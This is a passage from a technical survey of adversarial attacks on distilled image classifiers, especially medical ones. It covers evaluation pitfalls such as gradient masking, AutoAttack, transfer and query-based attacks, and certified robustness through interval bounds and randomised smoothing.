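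Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence without using the distilled network's gradients. They attacked an undefended MNIST network with a large $\kappa$, so that the wrong class scored much higher than any other, and gave the altered images to the distilled network. At $\kappa = 40$, the distilled network also misclassified every image.

Tests with FGSM did not reveal the weakness of defensive distillation. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also stopped FGSM. Carlini and Wagner found that it still stopped FGSM after they divided the outputs by the temperature, and they couldn't explain why. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepts that attackers can evade the original method and proposes a variant.

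Medical researchers continued to test distillation against such attacks. One study of brain-tumour segmentation on MRI tested it as a defence against FGSM and two iterative versions of FGSM. Repeating FGSM doesn't make the attack stronger if the gradient is zero at every step.

### Adaptive attacks and checks for masking

An adaptive attack is designed for the specific defence it targets. Carlini and Wagner's division by the temperature is a simple example, since it undoes what the defence did. Qendro and Mascolo's attack on every exit of an early-exit network is an example from the medical studies.

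A research team can't try every possible attack, but several inexpensive checks show whether the attack it used was working:

| Check | What a working attack gives | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Attack an undefended network | Accuracy near 0% at common budgets | The undefended network does well |
| Use many more steps | Accuracy levels off | Accuracy keeps falling |
| Restart from many random points | Accuracy falls slightly | Each restart finds many new failures |
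| Use a loss based on raw outputs | Similar accuracy | A large fall |
| Run a black-box attack | Higher accuracy than under white-box attack | Lower accuracy |
| Remove the limit on the budget | 0% accuracy | Some accuracy remains |

The last check works because an attacker with no limit could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. If the classifier still outputs "cat", the attack must have missed an obvious solution. The black-box check works because an attacker with the model's weights can do everything an outsider can. If the outsider's attack succeeds more often, something has blocked the gradients.

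*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2021) tested nine defences, most of them from leading conferences, against black-box attacks. The adaptive version of the attack relabels the training images with the defended model's own answers, trains a copy on those labels, and attacks the copy. Seven of the nine defences, none of which was adversarial distillation, improved security by less than 25% compared with no defence.

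These checks can miss masking too. Mahmood and colleagues note that masking can also stop black-box attacks that rely on a model's probabilities. If the model always outputs 100% and 0%, the attacker can't tell whether a small change to the image helped. Passing every check is therefore necessary but doesn't prove that a model is robust.

### What AutoAttack does

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 to make several of these checks automatic. It has four parts:

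| Part | How it searches |
|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Runs PGD but reduces its own step size when progress stalls |
| Targeted APGD with the DLR loss | Aims at one wrong class at a time, using raw outputs |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class |
| Square Attack | Changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help, without gradients |

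AutoAttack combines four attacks, and an image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four fail on it. The AutoAttack score therefore can't be higher than the score under any one of them.

DLR stands for difference of logits ratio, where "logits" means raw outputs. In its basic form, the loss is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_y$ is the raw output for the true class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest raw outputs. If a network has raw outputs of 160, 0 and −40, the true class leads by 160 and the denominator is 200, which gives −0.8. Dividing every output by 40 gives 4, 0 and −1, and the loss is still −0.8. A defence can't hide from this loss by making its outputs larger.

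The basic form of the DLR loss needs at least three classes and the targeted form needs four, but many medical classifiers have only two, such as "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Anyone who reports an AutoAttack score for such a classifier must have replaced or dropped some of the standard attacks, and should explain how. A targeted attack on the plain difference between the two outputs would be a reasonable replacement.

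AutoAttack uses the same four methods on every model, so it is not an adaptive attack. Three of the methods need gradients, and they may fail even if the model isn't robust when a device rounds its numbers, adds random noise or cleans the image before classifying it. That leaves only Square Attack. An attacker who knew about the rounding could compute gradients on a version of the model without it.

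A distilled student in ordinary 32-bit form has none of these extra components, so AutoAttack suits it fairly well. But its AutoAttack score may not be reliable once a manufacturer quantises the student or adds a purifier.

### Why adversarial distillation is different

Defensive distillation never showed its networks an attack, whereas adversarial distillation attacks the student in every batch.

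This doesn't completely rule out masking. A network can also lower its training loss by making the training attack fail, particularly if the attack takes only one step. The student therefore still needs testing against much stronger attacks than those used in training.

The high temperature didn't mask the gradients for Goldblum and colleagues, because PGD still reduced their students of non-robust teachers to 0.0%.

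They also ran several stronger attacks on their MobileNetV2 students. All of these results are for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255:

| Attack | Adversarial training | ARD | Fast-ARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 46.9% | 50.4% | 37.1% |
| PGD, 20 steps, 100 restarts | 46.8% | 50.3% | 36.9% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 46.5% | 50.0% | 36.0% |
| Repeated FGSM with momentum, 20 steps | 50.8% | 55.2% | 44.8% |
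| DeepFool | 57.7% | 64.6% | 60.0% |

Running PGD for 50 times as many steps lowered ARD's accuracy by only 0.4 points, and using 100 restarts lowered it by 0.1. ARD also stayed about 3.5 points ahead of adversarial training under all three versions of PGD. Fast-ARD, which moves the perturbation only one step per update, was the most likely to have masked gradients, but its accuracy fell by just over a point at 1,000 steps.

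However, the three PGD attacks all maximize the cross-entropy loss, so they would share any weakness of that loss. DeepFool compares raw outputs instead, but it was the weakest attack in the table. Goldblum and colleagues ran their tests before AutoAttack existed.

### PGD scores against AutoAttack scores

Lee and Chung tested newer students with PGD, AutoAttack and a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses the gap between raw outputs. This table shows ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all with the same WideResNet-34-20 teacher:

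| Method | PGD-20 | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack | Drop from PGD-20 to AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 52.1% | 50.7% | 48.8% | 3.3 |
| IAD | 53.1% | 50.7% | 48.7% | 4.4 |
| RSLAD | 54.7% | 52.0% | 50.6% | 4.1 |
| AdaAD | 56.6% | 53.6% | 52.4% | 4.1 |
| AdaAD with IGDM | 57.3% | 53.9% | 52.6% | 4.7 |
| SAAD | 57.3% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 4.6 |

A reader who finds only a PGD-20 score for a distilled ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 could therefore roughly estimate its AutoAttack score by subtracting three to five points. This doesn't work for every method. B-MTARD, which uses two teachers, lost nearly six points in Takahashi and colleagues' comparison.

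The drop is small compared with that of defensive distillation, where a better attack raised the attack success rate from under 1% to over 96%. Undistilled networks are also affected. MobileNetV2 lost 3.4 points with both plain adversarial training and TRADES.

On harder datasets, though, PGD makes distillation look better than it is. These students also had a ResNet-18 architecture or a close variant, and each cell gives PGD-20 and then AutoAttack accuracy:

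| Method | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES (no teacher) | 25.1% / 22.3% | 17.2% / 13.3% |
| ARD | 25.0% / 20.8% | 26.6% / 19.9% |
| RSLAD | 27.3% / 22.7% | 27.7% / 21.4% |
| SAAD | 32.7% / 27.6% | 30.0% / 23.4% |

On CIFAR-100, RSLAD beats TRADES by about two points under PGD but by only 0.3 under AutoAttack, the stronger attack. ARD ties with TRADES under PGD and loses by 1.5 points under AutoAttack. Testing only with PGD would therefore greatly overstate RSLAD's gain over TRADES.

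Most of RSLAD's drop comes from the change of loss, since the Carlini–Wagner attack alone accounts for about three-quarters of it on both datasets. Extra PGD steps would probably have revealed little of the drop, so a test needs more than one loss.

Lee and Chung's black-box tests give no sign of masking. They used ResNet-18 students of the 63.4% teacher on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | ARD | SAAD |
|---|---|---|
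| AutoAttack | 40.8% | 50.4% |
| PGD-20 | 42.2% | 52.9% |
| RayS, 40,000 queries | 46.4% | 55.5% |
| Square Attack, 5,000 queries | 49.6% | 58.6% |
| SPSA, 40,000 queries | 51.3% | 60.0% |

Every black-box attack did less damage than PGD, as expected. RayS still reduced the ARD student's accuracy from 84.4% on clean images to 46.4%, even though it uses only the final label and no probabilities. An insurer would probably notice 40,000 submissions of nearly the same image to its website, but an attacker who owns the device could run them all in about seven minutes if the classifier takes 11 ms per image.

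### What a robust accuracy leaves out

A model's accuracy under attack at a perturbation budget of 8/255 does not show how accurate it will be at 16/255. Accuracy can fall quickly as the budget grows, as it did for Wiedeman and Wang's adversarially trained ECG ensemble. A graph of accuracy against budget is therefore more useful than a single number, particularly in medicine, where there is no agreed budget for X-rays or ECGs.

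Other kinds of change exceed the budget. Turning one dark pixel white changes it by far more than 8/255, even if every other pixel stays the same. A small rotation, a different contrast setting or a hair across a mole can also change many pixels by more than the budget without changing the diagnosis.

Lee and Chung measured some of this with OODRobustBench, a set of tests for conditions that a model did not meet in training. One part attacks images from shifted datasets, including noisy and blurred ones. Another uses six unfamiliar types of attack, some with larger budgets and some that don't limit the change per pixel. These are again ResNet-18 students of the 63.4% teacher:

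| Test | ARD | RSLAD | AdaAD with IGDM | SAAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, ordinary test images | 40.8% | 40.6% | 44.8% | 50.4% |
| Attack on shifted images | 25.9% | 27.3% | 30.4% | 35.4% |
| Unfamiliar attacks | 18.3% | 20.8% | 24.8% | 27.2% |

The students lose about half their robust accuracy under the unfamiliar attacks and about a third on the shifted images. The comparison is inexact because the attack on the shifted images was not AutoAttack. SAAD still leads in every row, so some of its advantage carries over to conditions it wasn't trained for.

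An attacker who can choose which image to attack is also more likely to succeed than the average indicates. The ARD student of the WideResNet-34-20 teacher had 85.6% clean accuracy and 48.8% under AutoAttack, so an attacker could change its answer on about 43% of the images it normally gets right. With five of those correctly classified images to choose from, the attacker would have about a 94% chance of succeeding on at least one, if the images are independent.

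### Attacks made on the teacher or on a copy

Many of the best teachers are public, so an attacker can download one, attack it, and use the altered images against a student whose weights are secret. *CIARD* includes this test for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a robust WideResNet-34-10 as the teacher. Both attacks are 20-step PGD at 8/255, with slightly different settings:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Attack made on the teacher | Attack made on the tested network |
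|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.2% | 64.7% | 45.9% |
| TRADES | 83.0% | 63.6% | 52.4% |
| ARD | 84.1% | 63.5% | 50.9% |
| RSLAD | 84.0% | 64.0% | 53.9% |
| CIARD | 88.9% | 66.3% | 51.7% |

Attacks crafted on the teacher lower the distilled students' accuracy by 20 to 23 percentage points, about 60% of the drop caused by attacking the students directly. These attacks require no queries to the student.

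Students show little sign of inheriting weaknesses from their own teacher. Networks trained without the teacher lost about 19 points on the same images, compared with 21 for ARD and 20 for RSLAD. Networks that learn the same task from the same photographs probably develop many of the same weaknesses even without distillation. Keeping the teacher private would therefore protect a student only slightly, since an attacker could train another robust network on similar data. This might be harder in medicine, where datasets are often private.

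An attacker can also distil the student. Lukyanov, Perminov and colleagues (2024), in *Model Mimic Attack*, describe a method that needs only the target's output probabilities:

1. Send the target a collection of images and train a copy on its answers.
2. Attack the copy with PGD.
3. Try the altered images on the target. If one fools it, stop.
4. Otherwise, add the altered images and the target's answers to the collection, train a new copy, and repeat.

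The attack provably succeeds after a finite number of rounds under certain conditions. It keeps producing points within a limited region around the original image, so two of them must eventually lie very close together. The copy has already learned the target's answer at the earlier point, so it nearly agrees with the target at the later one, and an image that fools the copy there also fools the target.

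The proof requires every new copy to have an adversarial example within the perturbation budget. If the target is robust to every perturbation within the budget for a particular image, this condition must eventually fail. The proof also gives no limit on the number of queries. The target in the experiments was an ordinary ResNet-50, so it is unknown whether the method would succeed against a robust student. The attack would be a realistic test for a medical device that displays probabilities, because a buyer can query the device as often as they like.

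### What an adaptive attack on a student might use

Goldblum and colleagues, Lee and Chung, and *CIARD* all used general-purpose attacks. An attack designed for adversarial distillation could use the teacher as well as the student. It might start PGD from a perturbation that already makes the teacher misclassify the input, or target the class most similar to the true one according to the teacher's output. It could also replace the cross-entropy loss with the KL divergence from the teacher's output, as RSLAD does during training.

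Attacks that use the teacher's perturbations or its ranking of similar classes would probably lower the scores by only a few points. A perturbation from the teacher is one more starting point, and 100 random starting points lowered ARD's score by only 0.1 points. AutoAttack already targets all nine wrong classes on CIFAR-10, so learning from the teacher which class is most similar adds little. With 100 classes, AutoAttack normally targets only nine of the 99 wrong ones, so the teacher's ranking might help more.

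This estimate is based on how standard attacks behave. Defensive distillation also looked safe under the standard attacks of its time, though it had not passed checks like those in the earlier table. A manufacturer has the teacher, the student and the training code, so it could try these attacks before selling a device.

### Which attacks the medical studies ran

| Study and data | Distilled student? | Attacks |
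|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, tissue slides and chest X-rays | Yes | AutoAttack at 8/255 and three weaker attacks |
| Jaiswal and colleagues, skin images and chest X-rays | Yes | FGSM and PGD, with a small limit on overall length |
| Dang and colleagues, heart arteries | Yes | None |
| Lan and colleagues, brain MRI and abdominal CT | Yes | None |
| Wong and colleagues, heartbeats | Yes | One white-box attack, number of steps not given |
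| Shao, Geng and colleagues, ECGs | Yes, same size as teacher | SAP, PGD, and a boundary attack made on undefended networks |
| Hasan and colleagues, malaria cells | No | FGSM, PGD-20, and examples made on another network |
| Mouton and colleagues, five imaging tasks | No | AutoAttack at 4/255 |
| Dong and colleagues, several imaging tasks | No | PGD and AutoAttack at up to 8/255 |
| Chen and colleagues, EEGs | No | AutoAttack at 3% of the signal's standard deviation |
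| Qendro and Mascolo, ECGs and EEGs | No | PGD, including an attack on every exit |

Xiao and colleagues' distilled students are the only ones in the table tested against AutoAttack, and their undefended network did suspiciously well, which is the warning sign in the first check. Dong and colleagues point out that medical imaging has no unified, fair way to compare defences. Even two AutoAttack scores may not be comparable, because the attack budgets differ and two-class tasks need a modified version of AutoAttack.

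The two distilled ECG models would be the easiest to retest. Their networks are small, so AutoAttack would take little computing time once someone adapted Square Attack to a one-dimensional signal. Wong and colleagues' task has five classes and the PhysioNet task has four, enough for the targeted DLR loss.

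## Distilling models whose robustness can be proved

Even if a network has been tested with AutoAttack, a better attack might do more damage. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget can change the network's prediction for a particular input, so it holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate.

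A network's true robust accuracy lies between its accuracy under attack, which can be an overestimate, and its certified accuracy, which can be an underestimate. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 2/255, one distilled network had 68.4% accuracy under AutoAttack and 65.1% certified accuracy. No attack within that limit can reduce its accuracy on those test images below 65.1%.

Distillation has improved certified networks only slightly so far. Nobody seems to have tried it on medical data.

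### Interval bounds

The simplest way to prove robustness is to pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose one unit computes $2a - b$, with $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.3$, and an attacker can change each input by up to 0.1. The output is lowest, at 0.4, when $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.4$, and highest, at 1.0, when $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.2$, so the attacker can't make it negative. If the output were the score for "pneumonia" minus the score for "no pneumonia", this would certify that no such attack could change the diagnosis.

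Interval bound propagation (IBP) repeats this calculation for every unit. It describes each range by its centre $\mu$ and radius $r$, and a layer with weights $W$ and offsets $c$ turns them into

$$\mu' = W\mu + c, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

In the example, the new centre is 0.7 and the new radius is 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3. The formula uses the absolute values of the weights because an attacker can push each input in whichever direction does more harm.

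The bounds get looser with depth because IBP treats the ranges of a layer's inputs as independent. Suppose a second unit computes $a - b$, which lies between 0.0 and 0.4, and the next layer subtracts it from the first unit's output, $2a - b$. The exact answer is $(2a - b) - (a - b) = a$, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6. IBP subtracts one range from the other and gets 0.0 to 1.0, which is five times too wide and no longer proves that the result is positive.

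Branch-and-bound verifiers get tighter bounds by splitting the problem into cases. Many networks use ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. If a ReLU's input could be either negative or positive, the verifier can treat each sign as a separate case. Each unit split this way can double the number of cases, so the running time can grow exponentially.

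Networks that are hard to attack can also be hard to verify. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) tested an adversarially trained network with 73.3% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. With up to ten minutes per image, the verifier certified only 1.2% of the first 500 images. The network may well be robust on many of the others, but this hasn't been proved. An ARD student would probably do little better, since ARD doesn't train for tight bounds either.

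### Adding a teacher to certified training

Certified training makes the proofs easier by computing the cross-entropy loss on the worst outputs that the interval bounds allow. Training on this loss alone greatly reduces clean accuracy, so newer methods combine it with a loss on adversarial examples.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, brought a teacher into this mixture. Their method, AD-CERT, minimises

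$$(1-w)\,\mathrm{KL}\left(T(x) \,\|\, S(x+\delta)\right) + w\,L_{IBP}(S, x, y)$$

The first term is ARD's loss without true labels, at a temperature of 1. The second term is the interval loss, which uses the true label and doesn't involve the teacher. For CIFAR-10, the weight $w$ was 0.5 at 8/255 and 0.01 at 2/255.

As in ARD, soft labels don't push the student towards complete certainty. For the earlier cat image, the student's raw output for "cat" should exceed its raw output for "dog" by only $\ln(0.70/0.25) \approx 1.03$. This may help certification, because a larger gap can mean larger weights, which also widen the intervals.

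The teacher is an adversarially trained network with the same seven-layer architecture as the student, so AD-CERT doesn't make the model smaller. Each cell below gives clean and then certified accuracy:

| Dataset and budget | IBP alone | Best earlier method without a teacher | CC-Dist (De Palma) | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.9% / 98.3% | 99.2% / 98.5% | – | 99.3% / 98.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.5% / 93.8% | 98.6% / 94.0% | – | 98.9% / 94.0% |
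| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.5% / 56.0% | 78.8% / 64.4% | 81.6% / 64.6% | 79.2% / 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.5% / 35.3% | 54.3% / 35.4% | 55.1% / 35.5% | 53.7% / 35.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 26.8% / 19.8% | 36.0% / 27.7% | 43.8% / 27.9% | 40.1% / 28.2% |

The table leaves out SortNet, whose architecture limits how fast its output can change. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, SortNet beats AD-CERT in both clean accuracy (54.8%) and certified accuracy (40.4%).

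AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy in every row, but its lead on MNIST is one image in 10,000 at the smaller budget and three at the larger. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, the best earlier method without a teacher is MTL-IBP, which has the same form as AD-CERT but uses hard labels on the attacked images. Soft labels therefore seem to add 0.4 to 0.7 points of certified accuracy. Melis and colleagues appear to have tuned AD-CERT on the images used for the reported results, which would slightly inflate its accuracy.

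The abstract's much larger figure, a gain of up to 5.4 points over distilling internal features, depends on a poor rerun of CC-Dist. That rerun used settings chosen for AD-CERT and scored 59.8% at 2/255, while De Palma's own six runs averaged 64.4%.

Those runs are better evidence that a teacher helps, because De Palma trained the same method six times with a teacher and six times without. In CC-Dist, the student matches the teacher's activations just before the output layer. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the teacher raised clean accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. On Tiny-ImageNet, it raised clean accuracy by 2.6 points and certified accuracy by 1.2. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, clean accuracy rose by one point and certified accuracy hardly changed.

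Provable robustness at 8/255 still comes with a large loss of accuracy. AD-CERT's student is 20 points less accurate than its teacher on clean images. The ResNet-18 distilled with AdaAD and IGDM had 84.8% clean accuracy and 54.0% under AutoAttack, compared with 53.7% and 36.7% for AD-CERT. The two networks differ in architecture, but a clinic that required a proof would have to accept about three times as many mistakes on clean images.

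De Palma also used teachers and students of the same size, and suggested trying larger teachers next. It is therefore unknown whether a large robust teacher can produce a small certified student.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gets a certificate by classifying many noisy copies of an input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee that most later work uses. The procedure has four steps:

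1. Make many copies of the input and add fresh Gaussian noise, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to each.
2. Classify every copy and count the votes for each class.
3. Use the count to find a number $p$ that the winning class's true share of the vote almost certainly exceeds.
4. If $p$ is above one half, return the class with the certified radius below. Otherwise, abstain.

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

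$\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. No perturbation shorter than this can change which class wins the vote. The noise is usually much larger than the perturbation, so noisy copies of the original and attacked images look similar. Because the votes come from a random sample of noisy copies, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, 0.1% in most of Cohen and colleagues' tests.

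The radius limits the overall length of the perturbation, whereas 8/255 limits the change to each pixel. The attack on the pneumothorax classifier could change each of 50,176 pixels by 0.02, for a total length of up to 0.02 × √50,176 ≈ 4.5. A radius of 0.58 is far too small to cover this attack, but it does cover larger changes to a few pixels, such as changing one pixel by half the brightness range.

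Suppose a student needs 5 milliseconds per pass and the device runs one copy at a time. The last column gives the largest radius that Cohen and colleagues' formula allows at $\sigma = 0.25$, when every copy gets the same answer:

| Method | Passes | Time | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction by a network certified with bounds | 1 | 5 ms | – |
| Smoothing, 100 copies | 100 | 0.5 s | 0.38 |
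| Smoothing, 1,000 copies | 1,000 | 5 s | 0.62 |
| Smoothing, 100,000 copies | 100,000 | 8 min 20 s | 0.95 |

Five seconds is too slow for single heartbeats or video frames but could be acceptable for an X-ray. Using 100,000 copies instead of 1,000 takes 100 times as long and extends the largest provable radius by only about half. With 100,000 copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph, even on a GPU.

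A device that needs the answer but not the radius can use fewer copies. On ImageNet, 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of the photographs, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. An attacker can also force abstentions, which could delay a diagnosis even if the model never gives a wrong one.

The single pass in the table gives a prediction for a new patient's scan but doesn't prove that it is robust. The network's certified accuracy is measured only on its test images. Running IBP on each new scan would add roughly two passes, or 10 milliseconds, but would prove fewer predictions robust than branch-and-bound. Melis and colleagues needed three days to certify their CIFAR-10 student at 2/255 on the 10,000 test images, an average of 26 seconds each.

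Distillation should suit smoothing, since a smaller student needs less computation to classify each noisy copy of an image. *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer* (2022) trains a student to match a certifiably robust teacher's outputs on noisy images, but its purpose is to speed up training. If no teacher is available, the method first trains one that is simpler than the student, whereas a small device needs the student to be the simpler network.

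Smoothing can certify a quantised student directly, because its theorem holds for any network. Interval bounds computed for the 32-bit version, however, don't automatically hold for the 8-bit one. Rounding can also make smoothing certificates false. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) constructs a simple classifier for which this happens and proposes a corrected procedure.

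### Certificates for medical models

The certified medical results found so far come from models that nobody distilled. Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation*, smoothed networks that outline organs and lesions. They used 100 noisy copies per image and removed most of the noise with an image generator before segmentation. These are the Dice scores for one network on chest X-rays:

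| Certified radius | Lungs | Heart | Collarbones |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, clean images | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.28 |

Scores stay high for large organs but not for the thin collarbones, probably because adding and removing noise destroys fine detail. Scores for small tumours and narrow arteries could drop for the same reason. The certified scores also leave out pixels on which the model abstained, which made up 12% of all pixels at the largest radius. Even that radius allows a change of only about a third of one brightness step per pixel when spread evenly over a 512-by-512 X-ray.

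For classification, *PromptSmooth* (Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues) adapted medical vision-language models to noise by training a few extra text inputs and leaving the model unchanged. On bowel tissue slides at a radius of 1.5, its certified accuracy was 29.6 points higher than that of an earlier method that removes the noise with an image generator. Certification ran the model on 10,000 noisy copies of each image, which would take 50 seconds with the 5-millisecond student.

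In *CalCErt*, Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) tried to certify a model's confidence instead of its answer. They grouped predictions by confidence and computed a limit on the gap between confidence and accuracy under a perturbation of length 0.1. On eight MedMNIST tasks, the limit held for 90% to 99% of the groups. It can fail because the method estimates how fast confidence changes from its slope at a single point, which is not a proof. On three other tasks, where the test images differed from those used to set the limits, the limits failed much more often.

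### What a certificate covers

The certified budgets are often smaller than those an attacker would use. A certificate at 2/255 could still be useful in medicine, where undefended models can fail at about 1/255, but it wouldn't cover pixel changes of 5/255. A certificate also proves only that the prediction stays the same, so a wrong diagnosis can be certified too.

Ordinary changes in equipment can also exceed the budget. In *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations*, DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam verified tiny classifiers of 28-by-28-pixel X-rays and skin photographs. They compared independent changes to each pixel with a brightness shift that changes every pixel equally, as a different exposure might. For one pneumonia network, the verifiers found failures in 23 of 80 runs with brightness shifts and in one of 80 with independent changes.

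DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam conclude that brightness shifts expose more severe failures than independent pixel changes do, but they tested shifts of up to 10/255 and independent changes of at most 5/255. A proof for independent changes of 5/255 also covers any uniform shift of that size, so the larger shifts must explain at least some of the difference. The test used only 20 images per setting, but it does show how a slightly brighter exposure can fall outside the range a certificate covers.

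Verifiers can also handle changes that scanners cause, if someone describes them mathematically. VeriVITAL's *Medical Imaging*, a tutorial on verification software, includes scanner noise, contrast changes and the uneven brightness that MRI scanners produce. It recommends starting with checks that need little computation, because the full analysis needs a lot. *Quantifying Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) reports that simple bounding methods scale poorly to whole 3D scans, and uses GPUs to speed up the calculation.
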